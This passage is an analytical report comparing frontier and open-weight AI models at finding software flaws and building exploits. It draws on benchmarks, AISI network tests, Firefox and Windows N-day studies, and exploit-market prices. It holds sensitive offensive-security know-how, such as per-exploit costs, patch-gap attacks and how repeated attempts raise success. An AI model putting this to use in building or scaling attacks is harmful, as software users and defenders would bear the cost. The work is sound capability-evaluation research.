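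Both failures were partly bad luck. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the right file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived the vote in 11 of 14 further tries. More search did help here, and all the experiments together cost about $12.

So a scaffold can do the narrowing that Semgrep objected to, at least for the FreeBSD flaw. This supports the critics less than it may appear to, because in nearly every test, the model found the FreeBSD flaw easily once it was looking in the right place. In these tests, no small model that had to search a whole file by itself found the OpenBSD flaw. There is one broader report of success, APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), by the security researcher Niels Provos. It describes a scaffold that repeated Anthropic's finds, including the OpenBSD flaw, with models such as Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1.

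The best answer to the objection is to find flaws that nobody knew about, because nobody could have revealed them to the model beforehand. Provos's scaffold also found new zero-days. AISLE reports that, in the same release cycle, its system found several FreeBSD vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not reported, although Anthropic had probably examined FreeBSD closely. flyingpenguin's *Seventy-Five Cents Gets You an Anthropic Mythos Killer* points out that Anthropic's own researchers had used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 confirmed high-severity flaws by February 2026.

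The ability is also older than either model. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of published evidence conducted for the US standards institute NIST and two universities, found that AI systems were discovering and confirming real vulnerabilities without human help by the summer of 2025. By June of that year, the company XBOW had submitted reports to reward programmes on the platform HackerOne, which judged 72% of 886 closed reports genuine.

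None of this shows that earlier models would have found the same flaws as Mythos Preview, because two systems can each find many vulnerabilities in a large program with little overlap. The most useful evidence on this comes from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company with access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Cloudflare ran other frontier models in the same scaffold, and they found "a fair number" of the same flaws but were worse at combining flaws into an attack. Cloudflare gave no count, so "a fair number" could mean a third of the flaws or nearly all of them.

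By the summer, elaborate scaffolds may have been losing their advantage. PentesterLab (2026) describes how the company Winfunc used open-weight models to find six flaws in NGINX, a widely used web server, while removing many of the detailed instructions its scaffold had once needed. The scaffold still had to divide up the work and check the results.

### Why false positives set the price

Real flaws are rare, so even a small error rate produces many false reports. Suppose a program has 50,000 functions and ten of them contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags 2% of the others produces about 1,000 false reports, or 100 for every real one. A model that catches only seven but wrongly flags 0.1% produces about 50, or seven for every real one. Most people searching for flaws would prefer the second model.

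In Clearbluejar's test, one pass over the 50 files cost about $6 and left 30 reports to check. At the same rates, running the model on a thousand files would cost about $120 and leave 600 reports. If we assume, purely for illustration, that each report takes an hour to check at $100 an hour, checking would cost $60,000. The whole search would then cost three times as much as Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, with nearly all the money spent on checking.

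The author then added a step to the scaffold that had the same model trace whether an attacker could actually reach each supposed flaw. This cut the 30 reports to five and kept the real FreeBSD flaw in all five trials. At that rate, checking reports from a thousand files would cost $10,000, and the cheap search would come to about half of the $20,000 Anthropic spent. Whether the critics are right about the price could therefore depend on this one filter. The calculation is rough, since Anthropic's figure doesn't include its own human checking and the author designed the filter already knowing the right answer. The 50 files also handle network requests, and may produce more reports than ordinary code.

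A filter works best when it can test a report by running the program, as with memory errors that cause a crash. All 112 reports that Opus 4.6 produced about Firefox were real. But someone still has to construct an input that causes the crash, which is similar to building an exploit. A model that is bad at this leaves more reports for people to check, even if it spots as many flaws as a better one.

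The crashes that a search produces also need sorting. In an experiment for CyberGym, a benchmark of software flaws, AI searched 60 projects freely. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that the search produced 759 crashes but only nine confirmed zero-days, or about 84 crashes for each one. However, only 35 of the crashes still occurred in the latest versions of the programs. A computer can check that by itself, which leaves people with about four crashes to sort per zero-day.

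Flaws in a program's logic, such as a web page that shows one customer another customer's records, usually don't cause a crash. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* tested eight leading models on five web applications, and its 2026 results showed many false positives when the models read the source code. For such flaws, a low price per finding can be misleading. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 found one common type of web flaw for about 17 cents each. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that combines the share of flaws found with the share of reports that were right, compared with 32% for Claude Code and 53% to 61% for Semgrep's own system. This means GLM-5.2 missed many flaws, raised many false alarms or both, and the 17 cents doesn't include the cost of checking which reports are right.

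*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) therefore proposes measuring the cost of each vulnerability that a maintainer accepts, instead of counting possible flaws. Few of the replications come close to measuring this cost. Vidoc, for instance, reports how often the models found the known flaws but not how many other reports the same scans produced, so its figure of $30 a file covers only part of the cost.

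False reports became less of a problem during 2026, and by October an attacker using a free model did not necessarily have to sort through many of them. Lbath and colleagues cite a test from that month in which 94.5% of the reports from the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, working in a published scaffold, proved true. Mythos Preview's rate was 90.6% when independent firms assessed 1,752 of its findings. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because many of Mythos Preview's findings came from code that experts had examined for years, and it was the only system that Lbath and colleagues credited with expert accuracy on such code. The rates also don't measure how many flaws either model missed.

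### One flaw in curl, and many elsewhere

One comparison that no critic designed comes from curl, a program that moves data between computers and is part of many other products. Several AI tools had already examined its code before Mythos Preview did. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability, which was of low severity, and produced four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

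The curl result could mean that earlier models can find nearly everything that Mythos Preview can, or that curl, one of the most carefully examined programs in the world, has few flaws left to find. A single program can't settle the matter. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a former penetration tester accepts the curl result but notes that Firefox and the security company Palo Alto Networks reported the opposite pattern.

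Epoch AI counted reported vulnerabilities rated high or critical across a wider group of 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview to Glasswing participants, which is consistent with a much better model but doesn't prove it.

Epoch AI was cautious about that reading because spending probably rose at the same time, helped by Anthropic's usage credits and a programme at OpenAI. If those organisations had spent as much on Opus 4.6 in 2025 or early 2026, they might have found many of the same flaws. A test that separated skill from spending would give both models the same budget and the same unexamined code, then count confirmed flaws. The crash test on 7,000 entry points comes closest, and in it the earlier model did better per dollar on mild crashes.

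The wider vulnerability records don't settle the question either. Lbath and colleagues found that organisations published 2.3 times as many vulnerabilities in the first ten months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. Fewer than 3% of the records list an AI system as the finder, which is surely an undercount. About 70% of the credits went to people who had never received one before, up from 51% in 2025. Most of them probably had no access to Mythos Preview, which suggests that other models were good enough to make them productive. But from June they could also use Fable 5, so the records don't show how much they would have found with older models.

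Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws were serious. Curl's maintainers and Cloudflare both noticed that it raised few false alarms. This advantage saves people time, so it mattered most to anyone with few experts to check the results, such as a volunteer maintaining free software or a small criminal group.

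## Can more search make up for weaker skill at building exploits?

Epoch AI was much surer about Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits than about its skill at finding flaws. It judged the model clearly better at building exploits than any earlier model it had data on. But a higher success rate per attempt doesn't necessarily mean the model can build exploits that earlier models can't, because an attacker with an earlier model can keep trying.

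Repeated attempts are better suited to building exploits than to finding flaws. Attackers can install their own copy of the target program and practise on it in private, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time. They can also easily tell when an exploit works, because it either gives them control or doesn't. False positives, which made up most of the cost of finding flaws, therefore matter much less here than whether the older model has any chance of building the exploit.

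### What an average success rate hides

Suppose two models each try to exploit 100 flaws, and each succeeds in 1% of its attempts on average. Model A has a 1% chance on every flaw. Model B has a 50% chance on two of the flaws and no chance on the other 98. The table shows how many flaws each model would exploit, on average, as the number of attempts grows.

| Attempts at each flaw | Model A | Model B |
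|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 63 | 2 |
| 500 | 99 | 2 |

A test with one attempt per flaw would give the two models the same score. With 100 attempts per flaw, model A could exploit most of the flaws, while model B would exploit no more than it had after the first few attempts.

Model B could still be dangerous. An attacker who wants to break into a particular program may need only one flaw, so model B is good enough if the victims run a version with one of the two flaws it can exploit. It is useless to an attacker who has to exploit one of the other 98.

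McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, distinguish a model's reach from its reliability. They count a task as within reach if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts, and they measure reliability as the share of attempts that succeed on such tasks. More search can make up for poor reliability, but not for a lack of reach, unless the model has a chance of success so small that five attempts didn't reveal it.

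Anthropic directly measured how reliably models complete an early step in building exploits, making a program crash at a known flaw. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave three models the published fixes for 18 flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. Each model had 50 attempts at each flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.8 each did so on only one. But in a separate test with three attempts per flaw, Opus 4.8 caused the right crash at least once on 11 of the 18, compared with 14 for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 could evidently cause the right crash for most of these flaws, but not reliably, so an attacker could have closed much of the gap by repeating attempts.

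### From a crash to an exploit

The gap was much wider at the next step, building exploits. In the Firefox test that Anthropic published in April, Opus 4.6 produced two exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview gained partial control of the program in another 29 attempts. In the company's internal tests, it says, Opus 4.6 had generally succeeded close to 0% of the time.

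The test left out the browser's other defences and didn't require the models to find any flaws. According to *Firefox 147*, an online summary of the test, the models started from 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found earlier. The 181 successes therefore can't be exploits for 181 different flaws. These conditions make both models look more dangerous than they were, but don't explain the difference between their results.

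Many criminals could afford to build exploits with Opus 4.6. Particle News puts the cost of all its attempts at roughly $4,000, or $2,000 for each of its two exploits. If "several hundred" attempts means 300, and if Mythos Preview used about as many tokens per attempt at five times the price, an exploit would have cost about $90 with Mythos Preview. On those assumptions, more search could replace skill, but each exploit would cost about 20 times as much.

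But this rate is an average, and two successes are too few to tell which invented model Opus 4.6 resembles. It may have had a little under a 1% chance on every crash, or a higher chance on one or two crashes and no chance on the rest.

*ExploitBench* (2026) gives better evidence on this because it records where each model gets stuck. Its creators, Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, took 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. A model gets the vulnerable version and the fix, and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit. Software then checks for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to taking full control of the engine, which would be like taking over one browser tab. V8's internal sandbox, which keeps a flaw in the engine from giving deeper access to the browser, stays on. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and Lee and Brumley verified the results.

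All the models could trigger flaws, but they stopped at different points after that:

- Haiku, Kimi, MiniMax and GLM mostly got no further than triggering the flaw.
- Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini often built the first parts of an exploit, but seldom got past the internal sandbox.
- Mythos Preview got past it nearly every time it reached that point, and then usually took control of the program.

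Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control on 21 of the 41 flaws, with three trials in each of two versions of the test. No other model did so even once with the same scaffold. If the other models had only been less reliable, they should have succeeded occasionally, so they seem to have lacked the ability. However, one earlier model did gain full control on two flaws when it ran in a proprietary scaffold.

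Cost per success can mislead. *Why browser exploit benchmarks prove AI security is already here* reports that a run of the benchmark cost about $36,400 with Mythos Preview and $3,100 with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex tool. If GPT-5.5 was the model with two successes, which seems likely, its cost was about $1,500 per flaw exploited, slightly better value than Mythos Preview's roughly $2,000. But it exploited only two flaws, compared with about 20 for Mythos Preview. Running GPT-5.5 12 times would have cost about as much as one run of Mythos Preview, and would have exploited more flaws only if GPT-5.5 had some chance of succeeding on the other 39.

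Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that thieves had robbed in 2026. Each model got eight tries at each contract, and only Mythos Preview exploited all 12. Every other model failed all eight tries on one contract, and every other model except Opus 4.7 also failed all eight on a second. However, a model with a 5% chance of success on each try would fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time, so these failures are weak evidence that the models had no chance of succeeding.

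### More time on each flaw

ExploitGym covers more software, with 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many other programs. Its standard version switches some defences off and gives models two hours per flaw. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the intended flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The totals rise to 226 and 36 if successes through a different flaw also count. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that attackers could fully exploit perhaps 60% to 70% of the 898 under these conditions, so Mythos Preview was still far from the maximum.

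Tabbit, reporting on the release of GLM-5.3, gives results for later models with two hours and with six:

| Model | Flaws exploited in 2 hours | Flaws exploited in 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 39 |
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 130 |
| Fable 5 | 181 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 216 | 293 |

Extra time raised every model's total by 24% to 36%, but GLM-5.2 with six hours still exploited far fewer flaws than GLM-5.3 with two. If each further tripling of its time added another ten flaws, GLM-5.2 would need about a year per flaw to match GLM-5.3's two-hour score. If each tripling instead raised its total by a third, as the first one did, it would need ten days per flaw, which is still 120 times as much computing as a two-hour attempt. Both estimates extrapolate far from only two data points, and extra time might stop helping before then.

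Z.ai closed that gap within about two months by training a better model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws. According to Tabbit, Z.ai expected only that skill to improve, but the model also became much better at exploiting flaws. Its score on ExploitBench more than doubled to 54.4%, still well below Mythos 5's 78%. An attacker who relies on open-weight models may therefore gain more by waiting for the next one than by searching longer with the current one.

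Epoch AI measured the April jump in months by combining about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Some people had thought the two models were equal because several tests used an early version of Mythos Preview and both models scored close to the maximum on the older benchmarks.

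The index supports Anthropic's claim of a real jump, but it provides less evidence about whether more search could close the gap. Most of the benchmarks count how often a single attempt succeeds, so they don't separate what a model can do at all from how reliably it does it. A seven-month lead could come entirely from better reliability, which an attacker using an earlier model could match by making more attempts. The ExploitBench results are the main reason to think that reliability doesn't account for the whole lead.

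### Attacks with many steps

An attacker targeting a whole network can use a larger budget for one longer attempt or for many separate ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has mostly tested longer attempts. Its simulated company network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In AISI's first evaluation, with up to 100 million tokens per run, Mythos Preview completed the network The Last Ones in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second network that no model had completed before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten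 runs, so the withheld model was soon not the only one that could complete it.

The token budget made a large difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's standard limit for comparing models on shorter tasks is 2.5 million, and a test with that limit would have suggested that no model could complete The Last Ones.

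Ten failed runs by Opus 4.6 don't prove that it could never finish. If each run had a one in ten chance of success, all ten would fail about 35% of the time. At roughly $85 per run, an attacker could buy 30 runs for about $2,550 and, at those odds, have a 96% chance of at least one success. But if the task required a step the model couldn't do, all 30 would fail.

Tests of open-weight models give some sign of such sticking points. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 progressed about as fast as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or was bad at keeping a long plan going. If planning was the problem, a scaffold that keeps track of the plan might help more than extra attempts. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 per run, so an attacker could have run it about 70 times for the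 price of one Opus 4.6 run. But it got less far than Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, and the extra runs wouldn't help if they all stopped at the same place.

These prices also leave out the risk of detection in a real network. An attacker can't practise on a private copy of someone else's network, and each failed attempt may alert its defenders. AISI's networks had no active defenders and didn't penalise actions that would set off alarms, so extra attempts probably help less against a well-defended organisation than they did in these tests.

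### Do older models stop improving?

AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, first examined this by comparing models released before November 2025 with models released that month. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that both groups did better with larger token budgets, but that the newer models improved more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, which individual attackers could easily afford.

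Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so steady improvement required exponentially more tokens. AISI expected the number of tokens used per success to fall at first as the budget grew, then rise because some long runs continue after a fatal mistake. Its results followed that pattern. Past a certain point, an attacker does better to abandon an attempt and start again.

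McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, extended the comparison across model generations. They used data on 71 cyber tasks for ten models, from OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 to Mythos Preview. The performance of all ten was still improving at 50 million tokens. This is good evidence for the critics, because tests with small token budgets understated what even the older models could do.

On The Last Ones, a long attack with many steps, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview had levelled off, probably because it was already completing most of the steps. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had also levelled off, probably because it couldn't get further, even though older models kept improving with more tokens on short, separate tasks.

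Newer models also gained more from the extra computing. AISI measures tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 40 minutes to four hours for one recent model, and from about two hours to 14 for the best models. The larger budget therefore widened the gap between them from less than an hour and a half to about ten hours. For search to make up for weaker skill, an attacker with the older model needs a much larger token budget than one with the newer model.

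McFadyen and colleagues compared models on individual tasks and found that newer ones gained mainly in reach and reliability. On the cyber tasks, reach grew most for the hardest ones. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. An attacker who tries several older models might therefore achieve more than any single model's results suggest.

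Splitting a fixed budget across several attempts helped only a little on some kinds of work. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones on the same total budget, using tasks outside cybersecurity. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on expert exam questions, but only from 67% to 70% on software repair and from 66% to 72% on work at a computer's command line. Building an exploit is probably more like the last two, because the model has to test and correct its work over a long session.

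On software repair and advanced mathematics, most failed runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. This repetition conflicts with the formula for repeated attempts, which assumes that each attempt is independent of the others.

### Exploits from published fixes

N-days are a good test of exploit building because the fix already shows where the flaw is. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, the models first caused crashes in Firefox's engine, then had three attempts per flaw to turn each crash into an exploit. Mythos Preview built eight different exploits, Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. Mythos Preview produced its first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. As in April, the models attacked only the engine.

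The gap was even wider on Windows. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program before and after each fix. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws that could let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Sonnet 4.6 crashed Windows using 13 of them, Opus 4.8 using 15 and Mythos Preview using 18. But only Mythos Preview built complete exploits. It built eight for a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 came close in several trials but couldn't put the parts together.

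Those failures don't rule out success with more search. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would fail all 63 attempts (three at each of 21 flaws) more than a quarter of the time. Mythos Preview's attempts cost about $250 each. If an older model's attempts cost a fifth as much, a 2% success rate would mean about $2,500 per exploit, not much more than Mythos Preview's $2,000 per exploit. But if Opus 4.8 always failed at the same final step, more attempts would not have helped. The study's results are consistent with both possibilities.

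Xiao and colleagues concede that, given enough time and a good enough scaffold, language models have probably been able to build N-day exploits for a while. They think Mythos Preview changed how many exploits an attacker could build and how fast. This is close to the critics' position. The concession carries some weight because Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its restricted model was exceptional.

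Speed matters especially for N-days because fewer devices remain vulnerable as people update. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations typically offers a fix to 90% of devices within seven days. An attacker with a weaker model can save time by running many copies at once, but that doesn't speed up a single long attempt.

The best test of a cheap model against a complete browser came in October. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how their team at Epoch AI asked GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox during its patch gap, the time between Mozilla publishing a fix in Firefox's source code and shipping it to users. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model first had to identify them. It had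 simple tools, the public information available on the day of each release, and no help after the first instruction.

GLM-5.3 built a working exploit for each of the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit was a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

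The $1,000 is the cost of another attack once everything is ready. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including preliminary testing and building a realistic offline environment. Spread over six attacks, that is at least $17,000 each. A criminal could probably spend less on preparation, because they wouldn't need to recreate the past for a fair experiment, but they would still have to pay for some of the failed approaches. Preparation adds less to the cost of each attack when a group carries out more of them.

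All six attacks succeeded, but they were not independent, so the result is less decisive than it sounds. Three of the six versions were small updates to the other three. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's protections. According to a news item on the Russian site linux.org.ru, GLM-5.3 rediscovered this flaw each time. This means that the model did more than copy what the fixes revealed, but also that much of the result depended on one flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The researchers expect similar attacks to be harder now.

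Xiao and colleagues measured how many of a given set of flaws a model could exploit, whereas GLM-5.3 could choose the most promising fix. Real attackers usually have that choice too. A model that can exploit only a small share of flaws may therefore be enough to attack a program that receives many fixes at once, as browsers do.

The experiment doesn't show that a model from before April could have done the same. Given two hours per flaw on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 exploited more than three times as many flaws as either Opus 4.6 or GLM-5.2, so its success is weak evidence of what those models could have done with more search.

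The same method failed against Chrome, even though Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 on computing there too. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. GLM-5.3 itself could still have had a small chance of success. If the $100,000 had paid for 100 attempts at $1,000 each, a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have had a 37% chance of failing every time. An attacker using such a model would pay about $100,000 on average for one working attack on Chrome, 100 times the price of one on Firefox.

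## What do exploit prices show about skill and effort?

The exploit broker Crowdfense has advertised up to $3 million for a working attack on Chrome. A weaker model with more search could be enough to find one if the price is high because the work is long and usually fails, but probably not if the price is high because few people have the skill.

### Who buys exploits

Software makers buy reports of flaws through bug bounty programmes so they can fix them. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports that Google paid $17.1 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025. That is an average of at most about $24,000 each.

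Hacking contests pay people to demonstrate exploits, but the flaws aren't always reported to the product's maker. An iPhone exploit that won $200,000 at China's Tianfu Cup in 2018 was later used against Uyghurs. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) includes this case in a collection of about 150 prices that AI research agents helped compile.

Brokers buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments, without telling the software's maker. Criminals buy from one another on underground forums. Antipov's *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (2026) describes a study by BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, of criminal advertisements for zero-day exploits. Between January and October 2026, 32% of the advertisements were for Microsoft products and 15% were for the website software WordPress, mostly its plugins. Some deals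 closed in under six hours. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that nobody had publicly described 77% of the flaws on sale. Buyers may have kept them secret, or some sellers may have been lying.

The same flaw can have very different prices. In 2007, the security researcher Charlie Miller tried to sell a Linux zero-day to the US government. One agency offered $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

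In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026), founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, explains such differences partly by what is for sale. It may be a flaw, a building block for an attack, a complete chain of exploits or access to a target. A software maker needs only enough information to fix the flaw. A government usually wants access that keeps working, so it may also pay the seller to maintain the exploit. A ransomware gang only wants to get in, so a stolen password may be as useful to it as an exploit.

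### What a phone exploit is worth on paper

The most expensive exploits are zero-click attacks, which take over a phone without its owner tapping anything. The table shows the highest published offers for these or similar attacks.

| Date | Buyer | Highest offer | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 (briefly $1 million) | iPhone, remote takeover |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | iPhone, remote takeover |
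| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | iPhone, zero-click |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | iPhone or Android, zero-click |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2.5 million | Android, zero-click |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | iPhone or Android, zero-click |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million | iPhone ($5 million for Android) |
| October 2025 | Apple | $2 million, up from $1 million | iPhone, zero-click |
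| Spring 2026 | Google | $1.5 million, up from $1 million | Security chip in Google's Pixel phones, zero-click |

Zerodium, Crowdfense and Operation Zero are exploit brokers, and Operation Zero sells only to Russian buyers. Crowdfense's 2024 programme was still on its published list in early 2026, when the security company TrendAI surveyed such lists for *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*. Between Zerodium's first offer and Crowdfense's in 2024, the top price for an iPhone exploit rose 14-fold, or by about a third a year.

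These are all offers, and no sale at these prices is on record. The $20 million offer, which Ellis called "irrationally high" in CPO Magazine, looks especially unreliable. The best-documented sale to Operation Zero was for much less. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight exploits from the company and sold them to the broker for $1.3 million, or about $160,000 each. *Confirmed Historical Prices* treats this as proof that the broker pays less than 1% of what it advertises. But a thief has little bargaining power, and the eight exploits may not have included a complete attack on a phone.

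According to the compilation, typical payments are 30% to 70% of the advertised maximum. Some listed prices may also be too low. Operation Zero's head said its rivals were probably paying more than their outdated public lists showed, SecurityWeek reported. One research firm said it charged three to five times Zerodium's published prices, according to notes by blkstone (2017), in *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights*. Part of that difference may be a middleman's margin, since Zerodium lists what it pays sellers, not what it charges customers.

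Someone advertised a complete iPhone attack to criminals for $17,000 in April 2026, according to Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026). Crowdfense, a broker, was offering about 400 times as much. Anyone who really had such an exploit had a strong reason to sell it to a broker instead, so this one may well not have existed.

### What the price pays for

The best data on labour come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The study examined more than 200 zero-days from one group of vulnerability researchers. Once the group had found an exploitable flaw, it typically needed 22 days to build a working exploit.

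Suppose a specialist costs $2,000 a day and takes 22 days to write an exploit, or $44,000 of labour. If a complete attack on a phone takes four exploits, the labour costs $176,000. The low end of Crowdfense's price range for an iPhone attack, $5 million, is about 28 times as much.

Failed projects could explain the difference, but only if about 27 failed for each one that succeeded, and each failure cost as much as a success. Fewer failures may be enough, because the 22 days leave out the search for the flaw, and phones have become harder to attack since RAND collected its data. Still, Ablon and Bogart concluded that labour explained less of the price than the exploit's value to the buyer and the lack of supply did.

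Buyers also pay to keep an exploit to themselves. In a 2024 criminal listing for an exploit against Fortinet's network devices, exclusive rights cost about $60,000 and a shared copy about $30,000. The seller had done the same work either way, so half of the exclusive price was for keeping other buyers out. The supposed iPhone exploit cost six to 19 times as much with exclusive rights as without them. Exclusivity is worth more if nobody else is likely to find the flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND put the chance of a flaw becoming public within 90 days at less than 1%.

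An exploit loses most of its value to a government when the software's maker fixes the flaw. The zero-days RAND studied lasted 6.9 years on average. SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reports that a quarter were gone within about 18 months and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. These figures are close to what a constant 13% chance of ending each year would produce, regardless of a flaw's age. Lawfare warns that RAND's data set was small and possibly unusual.

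An exploit's lifespan can greatly affect its price. If access to a target is worth $1 million a year to an agency, an exploit that lasts 6.9 years is worth up to $6.9 million, ignoring interest. If AI helped makers find flaws so quickly that an exploit lasted only one year, it would be worth up to $1 million. The price could fall by 85% even if exploits remained as difficult to build. The agency would need about seven exploits to keep its access for the same time, so its total spending might not fall.

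### Scarce skill or costly effort?

A high price alone doesn't show whether an exploit took rare skill or a lot of effort. Two markets could both have a price of $5 million for different reasons. In one, 500 people could build the exploit, but a serious attempt costs $500,000 and only one in ten succeeds, so each success costs $5 million on average. In the other, only ten people could build it. They nearly always succeed at a cost of $300,000, but several governments bid for their work.

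In the first market, an AI model that made each attempt cheaper would lower the price even if it was no more skilled than the people already trying. In the second, cheaper attempts would make little difference to the price until a model was as skilled as those ten people.

Better data could tell the two markets apart:

- **Failed projects.** Sellers know how many weeks they spend on exploits that never work, but rarely publish this. Many failures would point to effort.
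- **The response to higher offers.** If Crowdfense doubled its offer and soon received many more working exploits, many people must have had the skill but not enough reason to use it. If it received no more, skill was probably scarce.
- **The number of successful sellers.** A few people earning far more than their costs, year after year, would suggest scarce skill.
- **Larger experiments with weaker models.** Epoch AI's failed attempt to attack Chrome with GLM-5.3 cost about $100,000 in computing, only 3% of Crowdfense's top offer for a Chrome zero-day. Someone would have to spend much more before concluding that search couldn't produce an exploit at the market price.

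Prices in real markets probably reflect both skill and effort. Learning to attack phones takes years, so skill may be scarce this year because few people put in that effort ten years ago. But an attacker who needs an exploit this month doesn't have years to learn, and has to rely on people and models that already have the skill.

### Comparing prices with AI costs

AI models now build some exploits for a tiny fraction of the old prices. In 2014, the Italian spyware company Hacking Team paid $95,000 for an exploit that gave an ordinary Windows user full control of a machine. Mythos Preview built exploits of this kind for about $2,000 each. Anyday Security, which sells access to exploits for testing defences, reports in *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026) that it spent $48.65 on an attack on the Linux kernel with the open-weight model GLM-5.3.

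These comparisons exaggerate how much AI has reduced the cost. Hacking Team bought a zero-day with exclusive rights, while both AI models worked from flaws the maker had already fixed. Hacking Team paid much of the $95,000 for secrecy, which the AI exploits didn't offer. The same applies to the Firefox attacks that cost Epoch AI about $1,000 each. Anyday's median cost of $25.42 is even harder to compare with a price, because its successes include cases where the model only made a program crash.

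Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* is more useful for comparing search with skill. Xint, which also sells security services, tested seven public models on one critical zero-day in Chrome's engine. The best model from eight months earlier ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. One model found the flaw for $43 in July 2026, and another found it for about $4 in September. The older model failed despite spending more than 80 times as much as the newest one. That is what one would expect if skill was the obstacle, although one flaw can't show how common this is.

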